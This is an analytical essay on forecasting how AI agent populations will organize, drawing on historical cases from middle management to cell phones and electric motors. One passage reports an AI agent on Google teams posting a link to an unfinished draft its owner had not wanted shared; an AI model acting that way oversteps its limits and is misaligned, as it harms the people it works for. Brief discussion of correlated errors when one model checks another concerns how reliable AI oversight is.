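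Shared errors matter when one agent checks another. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both accept a given false claim with probability 0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8. With a correlation of 0.36, that probability is 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that, among 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Shared acceptance rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgments.

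These tests used short questions with fixed answers. Agents that work for days read different files and can test their ideas, so their mistakes may differ more. Even so, the results make it more plausible that in July several of OpenAI's agents independently misread the paper about their test. The results also suggest that a forecaster should not treat a population as diverse just because its models come from several companies.

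### Updates and shared standards

When a developer replaces the model behind a population, every agent can change at once. For example, OpenAI's staff updated the model during the Navier–Stokes work. Users of npm can protect themselves against unwanted changes by specifying the exact version of each package, though they then miss security fixes until they update. Agents' tools often lack this protection.

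Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called MCP servers give agents access to databases, calendars and other services. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 percent had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved their online address to a different host under the same name.

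Many silent changes may be harmless rewordings, but the registry does not record versions of the tools themselves, so nobody can use it to see exactly what changed. Removing left-pad stopped installations immediately and developers noticed within minutes, whereas an agent whose tool has changed may keep running with worse results for weeks.

Standards also affect which agents can work together. Without a shared standard, connecting every pair of 20 agent frameworks takes 190 separate connections. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets each agent publish a card that lists its abilities and how to contact it. Other agents can read the card and send that agent tasks. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 and that more than 150 organizations back A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members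 by October.

Backing a standard is easier than using it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counts only 5 users of A2A among 22 AI firms. Companies also have to decide how A2A fits with MCP and another protocol, ARD (Branscombe, 2026, *The protocol proliferation problem*). The standards are still changing, too. Version 1.0 of A2A replaced the status "working" with "TASK_STATE_WORKING", one of several changes that can stop old and new programs from reading each other's messages (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A v1.0*).

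Agents depend less on exact formats than software packages do, because they can often work out what an unfamiliar message means. OpenAI's July agents coordinated on a message board without a formal protocol. Formal standards will probably matter most where guessing is unacceptable, such as proving who an agent works for or authorizing a payment. Companies that control those standards could exclude agents without giving them orders.

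### Where agents stop behaving like packages

The comparison with software works best for questions about what a population of agents depends on. Developers can copy agents easily and update them centrally, as they do packages, so agents are likely to show the same heavy reliance on a few components and the same sudden, widespread failures. A forecaster can make this specific by predicting what share of agents would stop working if the most-used model or tool were unavailable for a day.

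Software ecosystems are much less useful for predicting how agents divide their work. Agents can set goals, bargain over tasks and appoint a coordinator, while a package does the same job wherever someone installs it. Agents can also look for a substitute when something they depend on fails. When left-pad was removed from npm, the packages that depended on it could not do this, and people had to intervene. Agents' ability to improvise should make many failures shorter than npm's, unless the fault lies in the model they share and none of them recognizes it.

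## Failed forecasts of how computers would change organizations

People have been predicting how computers would change organizations since the 1950s, and some of their forecasts have since proved wrong. Four of these failed forecasts are especially relevant to AI agents because they concern managers, markets and software that acts for people. Four cases are too few to show how often historical comparisons mislead forecasters, but they can help distinguish forecasts that failed because of a bad precedent from those that failed for other reasons.

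### When to blame the precedent

A forecast can fail even when the forecaster chose a good reference class. About 40 percent of the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox remembered never finished. If a forecaster gives a similar team a 60 percent chance of finishing and it gives up, the reference class may still be the right one. A forecaster can also get the direction right and the date wrong, or reason badly from a sound precedent. A critic who blames the precedent should therefore be able to do three things:

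1. Name the precedent that the forecaster used, preferably from the forecaster's own words.
2. Name a structural feature that differed between the precedent and the new case.
3. Show that this difference caused the error. The best evidence is that the forecast came true where the feature matched and failed where it didn't. The order of events and the accounts of people involved can also help.

Critics often stop after step 2. Any two cases differ in many ways, so in hindsight it is easy to pick one difference and call it the cause.

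### Computers and middle managers

In "Management in the 1980s," a 1958 Harvard Business Review article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that by the late 1980s, computers and mathematical methods of management would reduce the number of middle managers. They also expected top managers to do more of the creative work and large companies to centralize again. The forecast was bold because companies were then decentralizing and hiring many middle managers.

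Leavitt and Whisler's main precedent was scientific management. Early in the twentieth century, Frederick Taylor and his followers took the planning of factory work from workers and gave it to engineers. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to cause a similar shift, moving planning from middle managers to executives and a small group of specialists.

Middle management at first grew, contrary to forecasts that computers would shrink it. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker says that a twenty-year middle-management boom began just as such forecasts were spreading. Drucker was attacking a more extreme forecast, that middle managers would disappear by 1980. But his later essay *Slimming Management's Midriff* reports that in many companies, middle management had grown three or four times faster than sales, which company growth alone can't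 explain. If sales rise by 10 percent and the number of managers by 30 percent, a company has 18 percent more managers for each dollar of sales (1.3/1.1).

The forecast looked much better by its deadline. According to one estimate, American organizations shed more than a million managers and staff professionals between 1979 and the late 1980s. At a large oil company, a new computer system did work that had occupied scores of analysts and middle managers. However, the company had cut its management by 40 percent before the president asked for the system. The system made the smaller staff workable but doesn't seem to have caused the cut. Executives could also monitor operations more closely, which allowed some of them to leave more decisions to line managers, so companies did not simply centralize.

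Later research did not settle whether computers reduce middle management. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) notes that nearly all Fortune 1000 firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s and that many people credited computers, although earlier research had found that computers increased middle management. Gavett and Sawhney's *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (2025) reports that middle managers' share of the American labor force has risen.

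Managers helped decide how their companies used computers, whereas workers in Taylor's factories had little say in how engineers used the stopwatch. A department head could treat a new stream of data as a reason to hire more analysts. Managers' work was also harder to specify in advance than factory work, because much of it was handling exceptions and settling disputes.

Both differences are plausible causes of the error, but there is little evidence for step 3. The computers of 1958 mostly did routine clerical and production work, so the forecast may have failed only because the machines weren't good enough yet. Foreign competition and corporate takeovers may explain many of the cuts in the 1980s. If managers' control over computers was the cause, the middle-management boom is a poor precedent for AI agents, because a lead agent has no department to protect unless its training or instructions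 give it a similar interest.

### Markets in place of firms

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) made what they called a surprising prediction that information technology would lead companies to buy more of what they had previously made themselves. The version published in 1987 described this as "an overall shift toward proportionately more use of markets".

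The argument starts from Coase's comparison of the costs of firms and markets. Markets have lower production costs because many buyers can share one supplier's equipment. They have higher coordination costs because buyers must find suppliers and protect themselves from dishonest ones. Computers make coordination cheaper for both, but this helps markets more because they need more of it. The following invented costs for one component show how the argument works and how it can fail:

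| | Make it in the firm | Buy it in a market |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $90 | $80 |
| Original coordination cost | $10 | $30 |
| Original total | $100 | $110 |
| Total if both coordination costs fall by 60 percent | $94 | $92 |
| Total if the firm's coordination cost falls by 80 percent and the market's by 50 percent | $92 | $95 |

If coordination costs in markets and firms keep falling at the same rate, markets must eventually become cheaper overall, because only their advantage in production costs will remain. Firms can remain cheaper if their own coordination costs fall faster.

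Malone and colleagues offered airline booking as a precedent. Computerized reservation systems had helped travel agents raise their share of bookings from 35 to 70 percent, taking business from the airlines' own sales departments. But airline seats are easy to describe and much the same for every buyer, and Malone and colleagues knew this mattered. They expected companies to keep close ties with a single supplier for complex, customized products, though they also expected such products to become less of an obstacle as factories grew more flexible and computers made detailed descriptions easier to exchange.

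For a while, the evidence supported the forecasts. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used data from 1976 to 1989 and found that investment in information technology was associated with later decreases in firm size. Lorin Hitt's 1999 study of 549 large companies found that those using more information technology did less of their production themselves.

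After that, the trend in firm size reversed. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that, among about 5,000 American firms, those that invested more in information technology gained sales and market share. The effects on employment were smaller and disappeared in some of the stricter tests. In the paper's model, this happens because a company can use computers to copy the methods of its most efficient branch to all the others, so it grows without hiring in proportion. Walmart's market share, for example, rose from 9 percent in 1987 to about 30 percent around 2000.

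Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe a change in relative costs like the one in the table's last row. In the 1980s and 1990s, computers mainly made it cheaper to deal with other companies. Over the last two decades, company-wide software and cloud computing have made internal coordination much cheaper. This change is fairly good evidence about why firms grew, though economies of scale also favored large firms.

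Growth in firm size is weaker evidence against the original forecast, which was about the balance between firms and markets. A retailer that doubles its sales while buying all its goods from outside suppliers becomes a bigger firm and also makes more use of markets. Testing the forecast properly would require measuring how much of the economy's work passes between companies and how much stays inside them.

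Clemons, Reddi and Row (1993) wrote an early reply to Malone and colleagues, *The Impact of Information Technology on the Organization of Economic Activity*. They agreed that companies would outsource more, because computers could make outside suppliers easier to monitor. But they expected companies to use fewer suppliers for longer, because suppliers become cheaper and better to work with as a relationship continues. They called this the "move to the middle". AI agents with different principals may do the same, since returning to a supplier they have already checked saves tokens.

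The airline precedent may have made the forecast seem more general than it was, but Malone and colleagues stated its limits themselves. Their larger mistake was to assume that the cost of coordinating work inside a firm would not fall faster than the cost of trading between firms. A forecast about AI agents that makes the same assumption could fail for the same reason, because copying a good method to a thousand agents is even easier than copying it to a thousand stores.

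### Economies of software agents

In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should trade with one another. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs pay for memory and processing time, charge for their services and earn royalties for the people who wrote them.

One of its examples has two computers and two tasks. Both tasks would run better on the faster computer, but simulating fluid flow requires that machine's special hardware, while proving theorems would lose little on the slower one. A scheduler that assigns machines by priority alone gives the faster one to the theorem prover if its task ranks higher. With prices, the slower machine would become cheap enough to be the better choice for the theorem prover, leaving the faster one for the simulation.

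Miller and Drexler were unusually careful in using the human economy as a precedent. They listed ways in which software differs, including that an owner can copy a specialized program almost instantly, and warned that their case could not rest on analogy alone. They thought nobody had built such systems because programmers hadn't yet needed them and because, in small systems, the overhead of accounting would exceed the benefit. They expected both obstacles to shrink as computer systems grew.

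Computer systems did grow, but prices became common only between separate owners. Cloud companies now rent out machines by the second, and AI companies charge by the token. Inside a data center with a single owner, central software still does most of the scheduling, although *Markets and Computation* had called fixed, general rules for large mixed systems "doomed to gross inefficiency". This comparison, of the kind described in step 3, suggests that separate ownership was the feature that mattered. Miller and Drexler partly foresaw the result when they wrote that computational markets would consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Some centrally directed systems became very large, including one on which OpenAI ran 10,000 agents.

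The start-up General Magic tried to build an agent economy as a product. Its programming language, Telescript, let a program pause partway through its work, move to another computer and continue there. General Magic (1994) announced in September that AT&T's PersonaLink would be the first public network to use it. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes an electronic marketplace where agents would visit shops to buy theater tickets or flowers for their owners.

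White's technical argument for agents was that they save messages. To delete 100 old files from a distant computer, a user's machine needs a request and a reply to list the files, then another pair for each deletion, or 202 messages in all. Sending an agent to do the job takes one message. If each message takes a second, the agent saves more than three minutes, but at a hundredth of a second per message it saves only two seconds. White acknowledged that the advantage was greatest on slow, expensive or unreliable networks, so the main technical benefit of General Magic's approach was going to shrink as networks improved.

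The company also relied on the telephone system as a precedent. In Pen-Based Computing's *Speaking With General Magic’s Jim White* (1995), White recalled that involving phone companies was "the only way that we could imagine" to build the infrastructure. Until the end of October 1995, only phone companies could get the documentation needed to program the agents. By then the World Wide Web had become popular, and anyone could open a site without a phone company's permission. General Magic released its tools to the public and began adapting Telescript to the Web, but AT&T closed PersonaLink in 1996.

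Of the precedents in these forecasts, the telephone best meets the test for blame. White named it, it differed from the Web in who could add a service, and General Magic changed course after the Web showed that a public network didn't need a central operator. But openness alone might not have saved Telescript. Its agents could use a website only after someone had done a good deal of programming to convert the content into a form they could process. *Have data, will travel*, an Economist article from the period, pointed out that agents making purchases would also need money or credit, legal authority to make contracts and a secure system.

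Other researchers continued to predict agent economies. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, from the late 1990s, proposed that computers charge visiting agents and pass the revenue to users, who would spend it on launching more agents. Around 2000, Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues at IBM imagined an "information economy" in which billions of software agents would buy and sell, and simulated the price wars that might result.

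In 1986, Malone and colleagues imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would help air travelers. Meta's personal agent, Muse, closely resembles them. In the fall of 2026, it found that an airline credit belonging to Mollick was about to expire and, when asked, contacted American Airlines to request an extension. The forecasts of such agents came decades too early because software could not yet understand ordinary language.

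The forecasts were wrong about more than timing, because agents have arrived without the predicted organization. Mollick's agent used the customer service that the airline had built for people, rather than meeting an airline's agent in an electronic marketplace. Markets designed for agents may still develop, but so far the forecasters have predicted what agents would do better than how they would be organized.

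### Mollick's change of mind

Ethan Mollick's October 2026 post *The Dot and the Swarm* is unusual because the forecaster announced his own error. Mollick had thought of groups of agents as companies that people must design. He now relies on a different precedent, which the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power tend to outdo systems built on human expertise. For example, developers once wrote elaborate chains of prompts to lead a model through a task, until newer models could plan the steps better themselves.

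Mollick gives three pieces of evidence for extending the lesson to organization. The first is the Navier–Stokes project, where OpenAI supplied very little structure. The second is OpenAI's unplanned group in July. The third is that when Mollick asked Codex for ideas for a new post, it started three agents without further instructions.

When Mollick described three teams in a few sentences, Codex started thirteen agents. This shows how easy it has become to set up a group, though it took a person's outline to get one that large. The example doesn't show that the agents' own choice of a group of three was a good one, because Mollick doesn't report which group had better ideas.

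The two cases at OpenAI also reached the public because something remarkable had happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to the optimistic view that self-organized groups succeed nine times in ten, and a 70 percent chance to the pessimistic view that they succeed four times in ten. If three groups try and all succeed, the forecaster should raise the chance of the optimistic view to 83 percent. But if ten groups try and only successes become public, the chance of hearing about at least three successes is 83 percent on the pessimistic view and almost 100 percent on the optimistic one. Hearing about at least three should then raise the chance of the optimistic view only to about 34 percent. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many large groups have failed without publicity. Some failures are public, including the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem.

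The bitter lesson may also fit organization less well than it fits prompting. A developer can score millions of short answers and train a model on the results. A project with thousands of agents costs far more to run, and it is hard to tell which agent's decision made it succeed. OpenAI had difficulty training groups of agents that don't lapse into working independently, which suggests that this difference matters, but the successes of 2026 suggest that developers can overcome at least part of it.

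In a later post, *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) argues that models are still poor at working in groups of people. He describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to an unfinished draft that the draft's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see, and took minor problems to senior staff. Companies may therefore remain a good precedent where agents must deal with people's ranks and unwritten rules, even if they are a poor one for agents working among themselves.

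Someone can accept that agents organize themselves without welcoming it. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, points to the same 10,000 agents and argues for outlawing large swarms, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The success of the Navier–Stokes project is evidence on Mollick's question of whether a group needs human managers to do good work, but not on Davenport's question of whether anyone could notice and stop bad work.

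The evidence justifies a smaller change of mind than the one Mollick announced. It is a good reason to stop assuming that people must design every large group of agents. The second Fermat project, in which 1,000 agents worked without a specialized platform, strengthens that reason. But the evidence doesn't show that design no longer helps, because nobody has published a comparison of designed and self-organized groups using the same model, task and budget.

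### What the forecasters treated as fixed

In all four cases, the forecasters considered one effect of a technology and neglected another that worked against it. Computers made it cheaper to pass information up a company, but they also produced more information for managers to analyze. They lowered both the cost of dealing with suppliers and the cost of running a large firm. Larger computer systems were harder to schedule centrally, but they gave the central scheduler more computing power. Better networks gave General Magic's agents more people to serve, but removed much of the reason to send an agent anywhere. As AI companies learned to run more agents at once, the agents were also getting better at organizing themselves.

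Forecasters could have noticed some of this at the time. Writers disagreed almost immediately about how computers would affect centralization. MIT Sloan Management Review's *IT in the 1990s* cites a 1961 article by J. F. Burlingame that linked information technology to decentralization. Malone and colleagues described how American business had moved from small firms to large hierarchies over the previous century. The telegraph and telephone had spread over the same period, so there was already a precedent for cheaper communication accompanying bigger firms. White had stated in print that Telescript's advantage depended on poor networks. Mollick's newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, published "The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can" in July 2025, so the precedent behind the reversal was available more than a year earlier.

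Forecasters could not reasonably have predicted the other causes of failure. Nobody in 1958 could have been expected to foresee microcomputers on managers' desks, and in 1994 nobody had a good way to estimate when software could read an ordinary web page. A forecaster can allow for such surprises only by giving wide ranges of dates.

Anyone forecasting how AI agents will organize should therefore consider how each expected change would affect every competing form of organization. Someone who predicts that easier communication will cause agents to trade in markets should also work out how it would affect a lead agent directing a thousand others. The forecast also needs a deadline. Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, which had one, looked like a complete failure in 1970 and a partial success in 1988. Because Miller and Drexler set no deadline, their supporters can still say that the agoric economy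 is on its way.

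## Failed forecasts of new technologies from the wrong precedents

Forecasts of how many people will use a new technology are easier to score than forecasts of how companies will organize, because someone usually counts the users. Researchers have also had enough adoption forecasts to measure how often they come true. The best-known failure was a forecast of mobile phone use.

### The car phone and the cell phone

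Around 1980, AT&T received or produced a forecast that the United States would have 900,000 cell phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) attributes the forecast to the consulting firm McKinsey. *McCaw/AT&T History* says AT&T filed it with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Sisodia credits AT&T's Bell Labs. The forecast is a poor test of any precedent because the original does not seem to be public, so nobody can check what the forecasters compared the cell phone with.

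A better-documented estimate came from a trial in Chicago, where AT&T offered cellular service to 2,000 customers starting in 1979. *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study Davis prepared with veterans of AT&T's project, reports that the trial led the industry to estimate the market at 2 percent of the population, which was about 4.6 million people in 1982.

The precedent was the car phone, which AT&T had offered since 1946. Davis defines mobile telephone service as a way for people in cars and trucks to call ordinary telephones. Martin Cooper, who led the development of the handheld cell phone at Motorola, also told an interviewer that AT&T's vision was car telephones, though he worked for a rival (Tristram, *Everyone Is Wrong*).

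The old car phone service differed structurally from cellular service in two ways. The first was a shortage of channels. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, and nearby systems interfered with each other. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that Manhattan had three channels in the main band, enough for three calls at a time. By 1980 at least 25,000 Americans were on waiting lists, some for ten years. The number of car phones therefore measured the system's capacity, and demand was higher. A cellular system divides a city into small areas with weak transmitters, which lets many callers use the same channel at once.

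The old phones also drew so much electricity that most had to run off a vehicle's battery. A cell phone only has to reach a nearby antenna, so it needs less power and could eventually be made small enough to fit in a pocket.

The 2 percent estimate was fairly accurate while most cell phones were car phones and the precedent still fit. The FCC's *Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1995) counts 5.3 million subscribers at the end of 1990, or about 2 percent of Americans. Portable phones were just becoming practical then, but ten years later car phones were hard to buy and the precedent no longer fit. By 2000 more than 35 percent of Americans had a mobile phone, according to the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*.

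Other things changed too, so that isn't conclusive evidence against the precedent. In the mid-1990s, Vanston and Rogers wrote that companies sold cellular service as a premium product partly because of the heritage of earlier mobile services, but also because capacity was limited and each area had only two providers. The FCC then licensed more competitors, and lower prices would have attracted many new users even if phones had stayed in cars.

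Forecasts of cellular subscriptions improved once there were subscribers to count. American Heritage collects several, the FCC quotes its own from 1994, and RCR Wireless News' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reports one by the consulting firm EMCI.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune magazine | 1984 | 1 million by end of 1989 | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
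| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette | 1990 | 56–67 million by 2000 | 109 million | 1.6–1.9 |
| FCC | 1994 | 54 million by 2000 | 109 million | 2.0 |
| Herschel Shosteck Associates | 1994 | 60–90 million by 2004 | 182 million | 2.0–3.0 |
| EMCI | 1995 | 80 million by 2000 | 109 million | 1.4 |

The FCC's figure covered only cellular service and left out a newer type of mobile phone service that the outcome probably includes. Even so, every forecast in the table was too low. Extending the trend would have given a forecast that was too high. The number of subscribers had been growing by at least 43 percent a year, and growth of 45 percent a year would have taken it from 24.1 million in 1994 to 224 million by 2000.

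### Would another precedent have done better?

Ordinary telephones would have been a much better reference class. Hausman (1997) reports that 42 million cell phones were in use at the end of 1996, about a third the number of landlines, which implies roughly 126 million landlines. A forecaster who classed the cell phone as a telephone rather than as car equipment would have gotten the right order of magnitude for 2000. The right class is easy to pick in hindsight, but in 1980 choosing telephones required believing that cell phones would become small and cheap.

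Cooper chose a better reference class at the time. In *How the cell phone changed lives... by its inventor*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls that he and others at Motorola expected everyone to want a cell phone because they had seen how people used pagers and two-way radios. Physicians refused to hand over their pagers even for repairs. Police officers and airport workers did their jobs far better when they could reach one another on the move. People valued these devices for making them reachable anywhere, and that reason applied to cell phones too, whether or not the user was in a car.

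This forecast by analogy succeeded, but Cooper tells the story decades later, and he was surprised by how fast and how far cell phones spread. Motorola's sales forecast also shows why a method shouldn't be judged by a single result. When a marketing manager showed Cooper figures too low to justify the cost of development, Cooper told him to double them. The doubled forecast was fairly close, but only because customers bought so many car phones.

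### Electric motors in place of steam engines

A precedent can also mislead people about what a technology is good for. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network describes multi-story factories built around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. When electric motors became available, many owners at first used them like steam engines, with one big motor turning the old shafts.

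Anyone reasoning from that precedent would have expected electricity's benefit to be cheaper power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers moved to separate motors for individual machines between 1880 and 1930. This saved energy, but the more important gain was greater output from the same labor and capital.

Electric motors differed structurally from steam engines in how well they worked at a small size. A small steam engine wastes fuel, so a factory needed one large engine and had to place its machines where the shafts could reach them. Small electric motors work well, so an owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Owners got the full benefit only when they redesigned their factories, which took decades. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David's estimate that motors supplied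 less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive in 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the surge in manufacturing productivity came after the First World War.

This case is weaker evidence about forecasting than the Chicago estimate because it concerns what owners did, not a written prediction with a number and a date. The earlier move from waterwheels to steam might have been a better guide for the owners, since steam also changed more than the price of power by letting them build away from rivers. But they could not have used it to predict how large the gain from electricity would be.

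David later used electrification as a precedent himself. By the late 1980s, businesses had bought many computers, but economists could find little effect on productivity. *Computer and Dynamo* compared this with the slow start of electric power. If the comparison was right, the gains would come once businesses had reorganized around computers. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, and History News Network calls the 1990 version of the argument prescient. The analogy worked because the gains from both technologies were delayed for the same reason, even though computers and motors look nothing alike. But it didn't predict when the delay would end, so nobody could have judged it wrong in 1994.

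### How often technology forecasts come true

People retell the story of the 900,000 phones because the error was enormous, and they overlook smaller errors. According to Davis, for example, early forecasts for 27 new cellular systems were 14 percent too low after six months. A collection of famous failures therefore can't show how often forecasters fail, or how often the precedent is to blame. Researchers have tried to measure the failure rate by scoring whole sets of forecasts.

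*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for some event. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a list of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare and summarized Parente and Anderson-Parente's 30-year test of forecasts about mental health care.

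| Review | Forecasts | When a forecast counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | The event came within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18, made in 1981 for 2011 | The event happened or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
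| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | The technology existed somewhere | "Quite high" |

The results differ partly because the studies score forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues count a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 as successful if the event happens between 2007 and 2013. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 gets a window twice as wide, from 2014 to 2026, so the drop to 14 percent understates the loss of accuracy. Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists make 637 assessments. A forecast earned full credit if any developed country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, and it could also earn partial credit. A prediction in 1980 that cell phones would exist by 2000 would have earned full credit, regardless of how many users it predicted.

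The mental health result is respectable but rests on only 18 forecasts, half that something would happen and half that it wouldn't. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 of them right about 5 percent of the time.

Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts, and only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later, so the string of low forecasts for mobile phones does not reflect general pessimism among forecasters.

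One of the better quantitative methods uses a technology's own past as the reference class. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, three doublings cut the cost by about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several such laws by using earlier data to forecast known later data. Wright's law did best, followed closely by Moore's law, under which cost falls at a steady rate over time. Errors for both grew the further ahead the forecast went.

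Adding detail to a model does not always improve its forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) predicted which technological capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about each capability's past record, and a second added twenty facts about the products on the market. Each model made 2,393 predictions. The second ranked the capabilities less accurately in most years and was overconfident when it gave high probabilities.

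This evidence favors forecasting from a technology's own record where one exists. A product has no such record before launch, and *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) notes that forecasters then mostly rely on analogies or judgment. Even partial early data do not settle the shape of the adoption curve. Forecasters of populations of AI agents are in much the same position.

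### AI forecasters that trusted a broken pattern

Kahneman's textbook team ignored the outcomes of similar projects, even though one of its members knew them. AI forecasters sometimes make the opposite error and rely on past outcomes after the conditions that caused them have gone. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three examples from agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

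The questions come from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 1,417 questions about events that had already happened. The agents could search 15 million stored documents but could not look up the answers. FutureSearch reports that Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with an average Brier score of 0.131. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

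| Question about late 2025 | Agent's forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU Council amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between October 15 and December 31? | 95% | No | 0.90 |
| Will Argentina's peso lose at least 8 percent over the same period? | 85% | No, about 5 percent | 0.72 |
| Will New York's mayoral election draw at least 1.3 million ballots? | 25% | Yes, 2.2 million | 0.56 |

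In the sanctions case, the Council had amended its rules in February, April, July and September. The September package was a complete overhaul, timed to a mid-October deadline, and it left no reason to act again before the end of the year. The agent found all this and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the possibility of a pause because that "contradicts established patterns". The agent gave 95 percent again in a second run.

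Even apart from the deadline, the pattern did not justify a probability of 95 percent. Four amendments have only three gaps between them, none much longer than three months. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns three successes out of three into four out of five, or 80 percent. Knowing about the deadline should have lowered the figure much further.

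The New York forecast went wrong for a different reason. The agent gave a 25 percent chance that the 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots. None of the five mayoral elections since 2001 had done so, and Laplace's rule therefore gives a lower chance of 1 in 7, or 14 percent. But those elections had mostly been uncompetitive, and about 1.4 million voters could not take part in the party primaries that effectively decided them. In 2025 an independent candidate was courting those voters, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections. For the peso, the agent assumed that a five-day fall of 6.5 percent would continue, although an election six days away could reverse it. The currency rose about 10 percent the day after the vote.

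These failures are also a selected sample, since FutureSearch found them while looking through bad forecasts. It reports seeing this error more often than its opposite but gives no counts. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 95 percent will be wrong about one time in twenty. The agent's reasoning is therefore better evidence of the error than its score, because it shows that the agent had the relevant fact and set it aside.

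*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models on 287 questions from nine fields. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 percent. Good forecasters can have a share that high, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75 percent will be on the wrong side a quarter of the time. The paper's more relevant finding here is that agents sometimes applied correct evidence to the wrong case, which was one of the three kinds of error it identified.

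Newer models forecast better overall. On a later set of 2,386 questions, FutureSearch gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 0.120 and the older Opus 4.8 a score of 0.132 (lower is better). We can't tell from these averages whether Opus 5 is better at noticing that a pattern has broken, so anyone who asks an AI model to forecast from precedents should also ask it what produced the pattern and whether that cause is still present.

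### Four ways a reference class can fail

These cases involve different faults, and each calls for a different check.

1. The likeness may be only on the surface. A large electric motor could stand where the steam engine had stood and turn the same shafts, but it did not have to. The check is to ask what forced the older system to take the form it did, and whether the new one faces the same constraint.
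2. The cause may have changed. The shortage of channels kept the number of car phones low until cellular systems removed it, and a deadline drove the sanctions until the Council met it. Here the class was once a good one, so a long and accurate record is no protection. A record of how AI agents organize could expire in the same way when a developer replaces the model.
3. There may be too few cases. If all three of the agent populations documented in 2026 had some trait in common, Laplace's rule would give a fourth only an 80 percent chance of having it, and that assumes the fourth is of the same kind.
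4. The class may contain only survivors. After the Second World War, the FCC gave frequencies that AT&T wanted to new television channels, and Engel recalls that by 1968 broadcasters were barely using them. People who think of past communication services remember the telephone and forget those channels. Suppose that ten services launch, three of them reach 50 million users and the other seven reach 1 million. The average is 15.7 million, but a forecaster who remembers only the successes will start from 50 million. To check for this, the forecaster has to list everything that was launched, including what failed, before looking at how any of it turned out.

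## Comparing the five analogues and combining them in a forecast

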